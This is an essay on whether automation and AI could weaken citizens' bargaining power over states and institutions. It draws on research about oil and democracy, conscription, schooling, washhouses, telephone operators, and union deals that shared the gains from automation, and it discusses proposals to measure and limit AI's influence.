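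His estimate of b was −0.035, so a country as dependent on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria, with fuel exports worth about 45 percent of GDP, would score about 1.5 points lower because of its oil. Oil lowered scores more in poor countries. In a country of 20 million people with an average income of $800, a discovery worth $10 billion a year would lower the score by 0.93 points. With an average income of $8,000, the loss would be 0.16 points.

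The weak point in Ross's evidence is that oil no longer had a significant effect when he allowed for each country's permanent characteristics, a result reported in a footnote. Saudi Arabia, for example, was a monarchy before it exported any oil, so a comparison with other countries could wrongly attribute its form of government to oil.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo focused on this problem in their 2011 challenge to the theory. They compared each country with its own past, using data going back to 1800. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals, only 8 tended to be less democratic when their resource income was higher. Another 19 tended to be more democratic, and 26 showed no clear pattern. Haber and Menaldo's tests on a wider group of 163 countries found no harmful effect either.

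Andersen and Ross (2014) used the same data in *The Big Oil Change* to argue that most of those two centuries were irrelevant. No country produced any oil before 1860, and as late as 1949 only four produced more than $100 worth per person a year. Until the 1970s, foreign companies also kept much of the profit, so few governments could have relied on oil revenue even if they had plenty of oil. Then governments took over the oil fields or forced the companies to accept new contracts, and by one estimate the governments' share of the profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974.

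Andersen and Ross also objected to comparing oil countries only with their own past. Oil countries became more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other countries did so faster.

| Chance of becoming a democracy in a given year | Major oil producers (over $500 per person) | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| 1981–2002 | 0.7% | 3.5% |

At the later rates, a dictatorship with a lot of oil would have about a 15 percent chance of becoming a democracy over 22 years, compared with 54 percent for other dictatorships. When Andersen and Ross lowered the threshold to $100 per person, the oil producers' rate hardly changed after 1980, while the rate elsewhere more than doubled. So oil seems to have kept dictatorships out of a wave of democratisation more than it destroyed existing democracies.

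The size of the effect is uncertain and depends on when it is assumed to have begun. If it began in 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years, compared with 4.7 points if it began in 1984. Andersen and Ross say they cannot prove that the takeovers of the 1970s caused the change. Latin America seems to be an exception. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites research by Thad Dunning showing that dictatorships there were more likely to become democracies if they had oil.

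Even so, the reply is stronger than the challenge, because the theory is about governments that receive oil money, and few did before the 1970s. In a later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) concluded that there is robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. He was partly judging his own work, but the transition rates come from his critics' data.

### Whether taxes explain the effect

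Oil could protect a dictator because he doesn't need taxpayers, or just because he is rich. Ross's 2001 tests give only modest support to the first explanation. When he controlled for the share of government revenue that came from taxing people and businesses, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17 percent. Countries that relied more on such taxes were more democratic a year later, but the relationship disappeared after two or three years. He also quotes John Waterbury, a Middle East specialist who found that heavy taxes in the region had led to revolts but not to demands for democracy.

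Other results, such as oil exporters' higher military spending, fit an explanation based on money. But food exports, which take far more people to produce than oil, were associated with slightly more democracy. We would expect this if governments listen to people whose work they need, although farming countries differ from oil countries in many other ways.

AI could make a government rich and also reduce its need for taxpayers, so both explanations predict trouble, but they differ on when it would start. If money is what matters, a dictatorship that profits from AI could become more secure while most of its citizens still have jobs.

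However, oil revenue replaces only taxpayers. If a government also stopped needing soldiers and officials, the effect on democracy could be larger than any of these estimates.

### Norway

In 1995 Norway's fuel exports were worth 13.5 percent of its GDP, a larger share than Iran's in 1983. Yet Norway remained one of the most democratic countries in the world. All its men and women could vote by 1913, and it didn't find oil until 1969. Ross saw no discernible harm to democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States. Andersen and Ross cite other studies that found oil had no average effect on existing democracies.

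Norway shows that a government with a large income from outside the tax system can still answer to its voters, but it was not a severe test. Ross's estimate implies that oil exports on Norway's scale would lower a country's democracy score by about half a point out of 10, and the higher incomes that oil brings would offset some of that. Norwegians also do the work that produces most of their country's income, and the government still pays for most of its budget with ordinary taxes. If AI did nearly all of that work, Norway's government would depend on its citizens about as little as Kuwait's does, and no mature democracy has been in that position.

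Norwegians probably benefited from controlling their government before the oil money arrived. They could decide what to do with the money, and they chose to put it in a public investment fund. Citizens of today's mature democracies would also start with that advantage if AI profits began to replace income tax, but citizens of a dictatorship would not.

### Railways and mass armies

The sociologist Charles Tilly gave the best-known account of why states came to serve ordinary people. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), he argued that European rulers built up their states mainly to fight wars, which required money and men. People resisted giving up either. Rulers used force, but they also bargained, and over time they conceded parliaments, legal rights and eventually pensions and public services. If Tilly is right, people gained much of this because rulers couldn't fight wars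 without their money and military service.

The need for soldiers was greatest for only about a century. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) collects figures on the armies of 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000. Before railways, an army took most of its food from the land it marched through, so a very large one would soon starve. Trains could supply millions of men. The average army at war grew from about 180,000 in the eighteenth century to 480,000 in the nineteenth and 2.8 million in the twentieth.

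Onorato and his colleagues looked for sudden changes in the share of the population under arms during wars. That share was 2.1 percentage points higher after 1859, when France became the first country to make major use of railways in a war. It fell by a similar amount after 1970, when cruise missiles were becoming practical and a country could destroy distant targets without sending an army. The later result is less certain because great powers have fought few wars since 1970.

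They found no general increase after the French Revolution, which many historians credit with inventing the mass army. Eloranta and Hoffman give the revolutionary and Napoleonic wars more importance in their review of the field, *Cliometric Approaches to War*. Napoleon conscripted on a large scale but faced widespread draft evasion, according to Rouanet and Piano's *Drafting the Great Army* (2023). Evasion gave ordinary people some power to block even an emperor's demand for soldiers.

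Rulers with enough money could avoid bargaining with their own people by hiring foreign soldiers. In several important battles late in the Thirty Years' War, foreigners made up more than four-fifths of the troops under Swedish command. Autonomous weapons would also let rulers avoid this bargaining, but with less risk, since hired soldiers could desert or refuse to fight when their pay was late.

### Whether conscription widened the vote

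If conscripts won the vote in return for fighting, the vote should have followed soon after conscription. The first column below gives dates for universal conscription from Onorato and colleagues, who count it as universal once the rich could no longer buy their way out or claim an exemption as property owners. The second column shows when all or nearly all men could vote in national elections.

| Country | Universal conscription | Votes for nearly all men |
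|---|---|---|
| Prussia, later Germany | 1813 | 1871 |
| Austria | 1868 | 1907 |
| Japan | 1873 | 1925 |
| Russia | 1874 | 1917 |
| France | 1793–94, then 1905 | 1848 |
| Italy | 1907 | 1912 |
| Britain | 1916 | 1918 |
| United States | 1917 | 1830s (white men only) |
| China | 1953 | No competitive national elections |

Italy and Britain fit the theory well. Italy's 1912 law let men who could not read vote at 21 if they had done military service and at 30 if they had not. Britain's 1918 law let men who had served in the war vote at 19, two years earlier than other men. In 1971 the United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18, after years of drafting men too young to vote and sending them to Vietnam.

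Elsewhere the connection between conscription and the vote is much looser. Germany, Austria, Japan and Russia conscripted men for 39 to 58 years before giving nearly all of them the vote. In France and the United States, most men who could be conscripted could already vote. Women won the vote in many countries without serving as soldiers, although their work in wartime factories helped their case in some. Conscription seems to have given people a strong argument for the vote where politicians already had to listen to such arguments, but it didn't force emperors to grant it.

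People could also have bargained over things other than conscription and received things other than the vote. Onorato and colleagues cite research linking mass warfare to higher taxes on the rich and to the growth of the welfare state, which may have been a larger part of what people received in return.

### After the draft

Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away from anyone. Democracy spread fastest in the same decades that great powers came to need fewer soldiers, as the transition rates for countries without much oil show. This is fairly good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that a state soon stops letting people vote once it no longer needs them as soldiers.

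A weaker version could still be true. If mass armies helped ordinary people win high taxes on the rich, one would expect those taxes to fall once the armies had gone. Britain did cut its top rate of income tax from 83 to 40 percent between 1979 and 1988, and the United States cut its top federal rate from 70 to 28 percent between 1980 and 1988. But slow growth, inflation and a change in economic thinking could also explain the cuts, and Britain's came two decades after its last call-up.

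The end of the draft resembles automation more closely than oil does in one respect, because technology replaced people in a role that had given them bargaining power. But governments still needed those people as workers and taxpayers, and the smaller armies were still made up of people who could refuse orders. AI could remove both a state's dependence on its citizens' taxes, as oil revenue does, and its dependence on them as conscripts, as military technology did.

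### Schools that taught obedience

The political scientist Agustina Paglayan disputes the plausible view that states served people by providing mass schooling because they needed educated workers, who earn more and pay more tax. In Europe and Latin America, most children were already attending primary school before their countries became democracies, so politicians weren't competing for parents' votes. Industrialisation doesn't explain the timing well either, because Prussia built its schools before it industrialised, while England, which industrialised first, was late to provide them.

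Paglayan argues that rulers were afraid of the poor and hoped that schools would teach children to obey. She used figures for 40 countries from 1828 to 2015 to compare enrolment before and after civil wars. A civil war eventually raised primary school enrolment by about 11 percentage points, from a typical level of 20 percent beforehand. After Chile's civil war of 1859, the government concentrated its new schools in the provinces that had rebelled. Chilean politicians said they wanted to improve the morals of the masses and so prevent another war, and Paglayan does not think the schools were a reward for the rebels.

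Econlib's *Obedience School* quotes passages on Prussia from *Raised to Obey*. The king worried that peasants who learned too much would move to the cities. His advisers recommended a separate curriculum for rural schools, so that what children learned there would be "worthless in getting a city job". This suggests that the government's main aim was not to make taxpayers more productive.

Her theory does not explain every school system. Education Next's *The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools* points out that in the United States, almost all white men could vote before mass public schooling began, and that the American Civil War did not lead to the same kind of state-controlled system. Other researchers have found that countries also expanded schooling because of wars with their neighbours, partly to prepare future soldiers. Some children therefore did get an education because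 their services were needed.

But Paglayan's evidence suggests that a state which needs people won't necessarily treat them well, because it may find it easier to make them compliant. Slave owners depended entirely on the labour of the people they enslaved, and used violence to stop them from withholding it. Being needed protects people only if they can refuse to cooperate, and schools that teach obedience make refusal less likely.

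Her account also suggests a different reason to worry about automation. If governments built schools because they feared rebellion, then fear explains some of the schooling that *Gradual Disempowerment* attributes to the need for labour. Pupils may have learned to read and write as a by-product of lessons in obedience. A government that could prevent rebellion with automated surveillance and policing would have less reason to pay for those lessons, even if it still needed workers. It could also keep the schools and use AI to teach obedience more effectively than Prussian schoolmasters did.

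## When to let an institution go, and how to keep one

Few people would want to bring back schools meant to keep peasants out of the cities. Other institutions did plenty of good but were hard to justify once a machine could do their main job. Public washhouses and manual telephone exchanges both closed for this reason, although loyal users fought to keep them. Enough time has passed to check what people lost and how much of it they got back.

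### Public washhouses

In the late nineteenth century, British cities built public washhouses for families in crowded tenements who could not afford their own hot water, tubs and drying racks. They were built partly to improve health, and the historian Sheard cites research linking cleaner bodies and homes to the decline of typhus. Edinburgh opened its first washhouse in 1892 and had 13 by 1934, according to Harris's *Women against Washhouse Closures*. Women pushed their laundry there in prams, scrubbed it and hauled it wet from tub to tub. They also exchanged news and supported one another. The Sunday Post's *Remembering the Scottish steamie* describes nurseries where their children could play. Glasgow Life's *Ask the Archivist* notes that women in Glasgow often used the public washhouses even when their own tenement had one. Some may have come for the company, though better equipment could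 also explain it.

By the end of the 1950s Edinburgh's washhouses were losing money. Families were buying washing machines, going to commercial launderettes or moving away as the city redeveloped its housing. The women who still used the washhouses organised a 400-strong petition that saved two of them in 1962, and protests in 1969 and 1971 stopped the council from closing nine of the last ten. But only three remained by 1977, and they closed in 1982. Premise 3 held here, but the closures took more than 20 years, partly because the remaining users campaigned so effectively.

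Home washing machines saved less time than one might expect. Cowan (1976) studied middle-class American housewives, mainly in the 1920s, in *The "Industrial Revolution" in the Home*. Machines made washday less exhausting, but a woman still had to stand beside the machine, start and stop it, and feed the clothes through a wringer. Families probably also began washing clothes and sheets more often. Cowan cites a review of time studies which found that housewives without paid jobs did about as much housework in 1970 as in 1920, roughly 53 hours a week.

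The housewife had also lost her servants. Between 1910 and 1920 the number of household servants in America fell from 1.85 million to 1.41 million, while the number of households rose by a fifth. Cowan leaves open whether machines replaced the servants or families bought machines because servants had become scarce. A woman in an Edinburgh tenement had always done her own washing, so a machine at home at least spared her the journey.

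American families could also send their washing to a commercial laundry, which did the whole chore. Scott (2020), in *“Forced selling”, domesticity, and the diffusion of washing-machines in inter-war America*, estimates that about nine million families used one in 1928, when fewer than six million homes had an electric washer. The laundries' household business had nearly tripled since 1919, from $236 million to $700 million. Laundries pooled both labour and equipment, and the early washing machine replaced only the equipment. That is a reason to be careful with premise 2, because a machine can remove the need to share equipment while leaving each household to do work that was once pooled.

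In the South, most white families sent their washing to Black laundresses, who worked for low wages because they had few other ways to earn a living. Washing machine salesmen attacked this arrangement with racist claims about hygiene. The arrangement was convenient for the customers, but anyone who regrets its end has to consider the hardship it imposed on the laundresses.

### Telephone operators

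Before people could dial, an operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Connecting calls became harder as the network grew, because the number of possible connections rises much faster than the number of telephones. Ten telephones can form 45 pairs, and 10,000 can form about 50 million. Operators once made up more than half the workforce of AT&T, the dominant American telephone company. AT&T began replacing them in the late 1910s with a technology from the 1880s, and the whole process took nearly a century, according to *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021).

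*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares American cities that switched to dial telephones at different times between 1920 and 1940. After a city switched, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent. These jobs had made up about 2 percent of young women's employment. Women who entered the labour market later were just as likely to have jobs as before, because secretarial and restaurant work grew, though this recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Depression. But ten years after the switch, women who had already been operators were less likely to be working than similar women elsewhere, and those who did work were more likely to be in a lower-paid occupation.

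The telephone network survived and grew far beyond what switchboards could have handled, but callers gained little at first. An earlier version of the study, Feigenbaum and Gross (2020), describes the effects on prices and service quality as modest.

Callers also lost a service that operators had provided on the side. In a small town, the operator knew where to find the doctor, the police chief and the fire chief. In *911*, a memoir and history of the emergency number, Burton recalls that dialling let companies centralise their operators, so a caller in trouble might reach someone 500 miles away who had never heard of the town. Callers could instead look up the right number, but this was difficult in places like Chicago's suburbs. Chicago Public Library's *Calling 911, 1970-2014* says the suburbs had hundreds of police departments and fire districts with unclear boundaries.

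AT&T announced 911 as a single emergency number in January 1968, and a small Alabama town had it working within weeks. Chicago didn't have it until 1976. By Burton's account, operators had started moving away in the 1950s or a little later, so many places went a decade or more without a good substitute. A single emergency number was technically possible much earlier, since London had introduced 999 in 1937, as Smithsonian magazine's *Dial Up the Story of the First 911 Call* points out. Burton suspects that AT&T wanted public agencies to pay for answering emergency calls. He has no proof of the motive, but the agencies did end up paying much of the cost, and he thinks 911 has saved many lives. The old system had drawbacks too, since Burton's operators knew which bars the police chief drank in and who his girlfriends were.

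The last hand-cranked exchange in the United States, in Bryant Pond, Maine, ended against its users' wishes. Its two operators worked from the owner's back parlour. They could track down volunteer firefighters quickly, and a child could get help by cranking the phone and giving his name. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Last US hand-crank phone system may be disconnected*, 72 percent of the subscribers polled wanted to keep the system and 10 percent wanted to dial. But the owner was retiring, had sold the company, and doubted that the old system could cover its costs. In 1982 the state's regulators voted two to one to allow the change to dial, while accepting that service would get worse.

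### Four questions to ask before closing

These cases suggest four questions to ask about an institution that automation threatens.

1. **Is some shared cost still there?** If not, people have little reason to keep pooling their money. The cost that remains may be a less obvious one, like the labour in a commercial laundry.
2. **Who depends on the side functions?** The answer should include people who never use the institution, such as taxpayers who benefit from a newspaper they don't read.
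3. **Can those functions be provided separately?** Emergency calls could be, once somebody paid for it. The company at a washhouse is harder to replace, because women met there without having to arrange it. A social club attracts only people who already want to join one.
4. **Could the institution be rebuilt if closing it proved a mistake?** A launderette can be. Residents of Anfield, in Liverpool, opened one in 2019 that doubles as a social space, and TCPA's *Kitty’s Launderette* explains that they named it after a pioneer of the washhouse movement. It took about three years of planning and fundraising, according to Kitty’s Launderette's *Our History*. One launderette is much less than Edinburgh's 13 washhouses, but it provides both things people missed.

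The table gives rough answers for five cases.

| | Shared cost left? | Who depends on the side functions? | Separate provision? | Rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washhouse | Little, once homes have machines | Women who came for company and help | Partly | A few years |
| Manual telephone exchange | The network, but not the operators | Callers in an emergency | Yes, through 911 | Slow, because it needs local knowledge |
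| Bus in a quiet suburb | Very little | People who can't drive or pay for taxis | Yes, through subsidised rides | Fairly quick |
| Railway in a crowded city | Yes, road space | Most of the city, including drivers | Hardly | Decades, if the land has gone |
| Local newspaper | Yes, reporters' pay | All local taxpayers | Yes, if someone pays | Several years |

The fourth question matters most when the answers to the others are uncertain. Suppose, with invented figures, that closing a service would save $1 million a year but has a 20 percent chance of being a mistake, and that waiting three years would show whether it is. If rebuilding the service would cost $20 million, closing now saves $3 million over those years but carries an expected rebuilding cost of $4 million, so it is better to wait. If rebuilding would cost $5 million, the expected cost is only $1 million, and the service should close.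 Counting the harm to users while they go without the service would strengthen the case for waiting in both examples.

The answers also depend on who gives them. Loyal users may exaggerate an institution's value, while an owner who wants to sell has an incentive to understate it. A trial closure of one bus route or one branch would often give better evidence than either side's opinion.

The test is least useful for an institution that no longer needs people. With an army of autonomous weapons, citizens would still share the cost of defence, but they could not easily get back soldiers who can refuse orders, because the government would have to agree to give up its new power.

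### A levy on records

If an institution or its side functions are worth keeping, someone has to pay for them. Bay Area voters taxed themselves to keep their trains. Two American unions instead made the companies that gained from a new technology pay part of the cost.

Sound films put thousands of cinema musicians out of work around 1930, and by the 1940s jukeboxes and radio stations were replacing live bands with records. On August 1, 1942, the American Federation of Musicians, under its president James Petrillo, stopped its members from making records. Decca settled after about a year. RCA Victor and Columbia held out until November 1944. By then, Petrillo had defied a government order and a personal appeal from President Roosevelt.

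The companies agreed to pay the union a levy on each record they sold, ranging from a quarter of a cent on a 35-cent record to five cents on a $2 one, or between 0.7 and 2.5 percent of the price. The union used the money to hire musicians for free public concerts in places like parks, schools and hospitals. In 1947 Congress placed restrictions on employers' payments into union-controlled funds. After a second recording ban, which lasted most of 1948, the two sides put the money under an independent trustee. The resulting Music Performance Trust Fund has lasted decades longer than the jukebox.

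The levy saved a side function, free live music, but it could not save many jobs. If companies sold 200 million records a year and paid an average of one cent on each, the fund would receive $2 million, or about $14 for each of the union's roughly 140,000 members.

It also left out the people who made the records. Their work brought in the money that paid other musicians to perform. In the 1950s studio musicians in Los Angeles rebelled against this and formed a rival union. The record companies later began paying some of the money directly to recording musicians. Singers, who generally didn't belong to the federation, kept recording during the first ban, sometimes with a choir in place of a band, and may have gained at the musicians' expense. The public went without most new instrumental recordings for up to two years.

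### Machines on the docks

West Coast dockworkers had spent decades winning rules that limited how much cargo a crew could lift at once and set the size of the crew. These rules protected jobs but gave employers less reason to bring in machines. In October 1960 the dockworkers' union, led by Harry Bridges, agreed to give up many of the rules in return for a share of the savings.

Employers paid $5 million a year for five and a half years, which came to about $29 million with an earlier contribution. They promised not to lay off fully registered dockworkers and guaranteed them a minimum weekly income if machines reduced their work. A man who retired at 65 after 25 years' service received $7,920. Alternatively, he could leave at 62 and take the same amount as $220 a month for three years.

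By 1965 the dockworkers were handling roughly 40 percent more cargo per hour, and the employers had saved far more than they paid. Trade was growing, so the income guarantee was hardly needed. When the union renewed the agreement in 1966, the retirement payment rose to $13,000.

The deal did much less for others who worked on the same docks. Casual workers and B men, who held a lower grade of registration, had neither the income guarantee nor the retirement payment. People who would have become dockworkers in later years received nothing, and most never knew what they had missed. Economists can't easily count these people, but the telephone study suggests that many would have found other work if the economy was growing.

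The agreement also affected the union hiring hall, an institution that shared out work by sending men to jobs in turn. The 1966 contract let employers keep some skilled men permanently, outside this rotation. The resulting dispute contributed to a 134-day strike in 1971 and 1972. The hiring hall survived but shared the work less equally.

Both unions bargained while employers still needed their members. Their agreements covered nearly a whole industry or coast, so companies that paid did not have to worry about rivals avoiding the expense. Unlike the rules that drove jitneys off the streets, the agreements let the public have the cheaper technology.

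### Measuring and limiting AI's influence

Most proposals for AI lack at least one of those advantages. *Gradual Disempowerment* starts with measurement, on the grounds that people can't respond to a loss of influence they haven't noticed. It suggests tracking AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, and how much money AI spends without supervision. For culture, it suggests measuring how much popular content people still create. For politics, its indicators include AI's role in the courts and security forces. They also include the complexity of laws, as a rough guide to whether people can understand them.

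Measurement doesn't protect incumbents and costs little, so it largely avoids both objections. But the measures are hard to interpret. Laws were complicated long before AI, and a manager who approves everything an AI recommends would still count as a human decision-maker. The paper leaves how to tell helpful assistance from displacement, and when the loss becomes critical, as research questions. Collecting the figures now would be sensible because later researchers will need a baseline.

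The paper also proposes that governments limit AI by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI's ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenue to support people and subsidise their participation in key sectors. According to the paper, such limits sacrifice value and will probably serve "mostly as stopgaps", and companies will try to get around them. Companies will probably try harder when complying costs them more. A ten-minute human review of a mortgage costs a bank little, but the same delay would make a trading firm miss a trade.

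Subsidies for human participation are the most open to abuse by incumbents, because every profession will claim to be a key sector. To limit this abuse, a profession that wants a subsidy should have to answer the test's second and third questions by showing that outsiders depend on its people and that nothing cheaper would protect them.

Competition between countries is harder to deal with. According to the paper, if only some countries accept the limits, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least influence. A ship bound for California had to use a West Coast port, but a company can buy AI services from almost anywhere. A tax based on the customer's location, as sales taxes often are, would be harder to avoid than one based on where the AI runs, but it would not stop foreign companies from growing faster.

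### Paying for public knowledge

The musicians' levy is a better model for knowledge sites than the licensing deals AI companies have made so far. Those deals pay a site's owner for old posts, while the musicians' fund paid for new performances that anyone could attend. A similar levy on AI companies could pay people to answer new questions in public or maintain open-source software. Like the revenue-sharing scheme proposed for open source, the levy would have to cover every AI company.

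Its designers would have to decide who receives the money. Paying according to past use would favour established sites, even those where hardly anybody still posts. *Prosocial Media* (Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related problem on social networks. It proposes that subscriptions and advertising reward the communities and creators who supply and curate content that a community values, with subsidies for new communities until they can cover their own costs. The proposal is untested and meant for a different kind of platform, but subsidising newcomers would partly offset the advantage of established sites.

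Fraud would be a bigger problem than it was for the musicians, because anyone can use AI to produce a thousand plausible answers overnight, whereas a trustee can check that a band played in a park. The fund could pay only for answers that someone has tested, but that would limit it mostly to software. The studio musicians revolted when their work raised the money and others received it, and contributors may object for the same reason.

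### Keeping some roles human

In *When Not to Automate*, Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026) offer a procedure for deciding which jobs to leave to people. They work at an AI lab of the Spanish bank Santander, though the procedure is not the bank's official policy. A role goes through five checks in order. The first is whether automation would bring a net benefit of at least 15 percent. The other four each score a risk from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.70 or more on any of them stops full automation.

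The first of these risks is the loss of knowledge that people have never written down:

risk = 0.4 × (1 − how far the knowledge can be written down) + 0.3 × irreversibility + 0.3 × importance.

The other three risks are weaker resilience when systems fail, exposure to future regulation, and loss of public trust. Depending on which check a role fails, the company keeps the human role, has AI do the work under human supervision, or has AI assist a person who decides. A British loan officer scores 0.85 on regulation, so AI would do the work under supervision. An adviser in a bank branch scores 0.90 on trust and would keep making the decisions. A final check uses the average score, so a role that scores 0.65 on all four risks still gets a human supervisor.

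The procedure's main advantage is that a company assesses irreversibility before it automates, when the answer can still affect the decision. But the lab chose the weights by internal agreement and tried them only on simplified examples. One is a senior role with five years of experience, high expert judgement and serious consequences for errors. It scores just 0.56 for lost knowledge, so that check would let the bank automate it. Staff who want to keep their jobs could also overstate how much of their knowledge can't be written down.

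A more basic limitation is that the procedure counts only risks to the company. A bank has no reason to include the harm to its profession from training fewer juniors, or to society from having fewer people who can refuse an order. And a bank that keeps a role for the public's sake may lose business to one that doesn't. The procedure partly reflects the value of outside rules. It issues a warning when AI does at least 80 percent of a process, measured by time, and withdraws the warning only if a regulator requires human involvement somewhere in the process.

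A rule that humans must fill a role is easiest to sustain where the institution has no competitors, so a country can safely insist on human judges and jurors. The rule would still protect incumbents, since judges would keep their jobs even if AI made fewer mistakes. A court should therefore be able to say what the human adds and let AI do the rest. Armies do have competitors, and a country that keeps human soldiers may fear defeat by one that doesn't. A rule for armies would probably need a treaty and a way for each side to verify that the other was complying.
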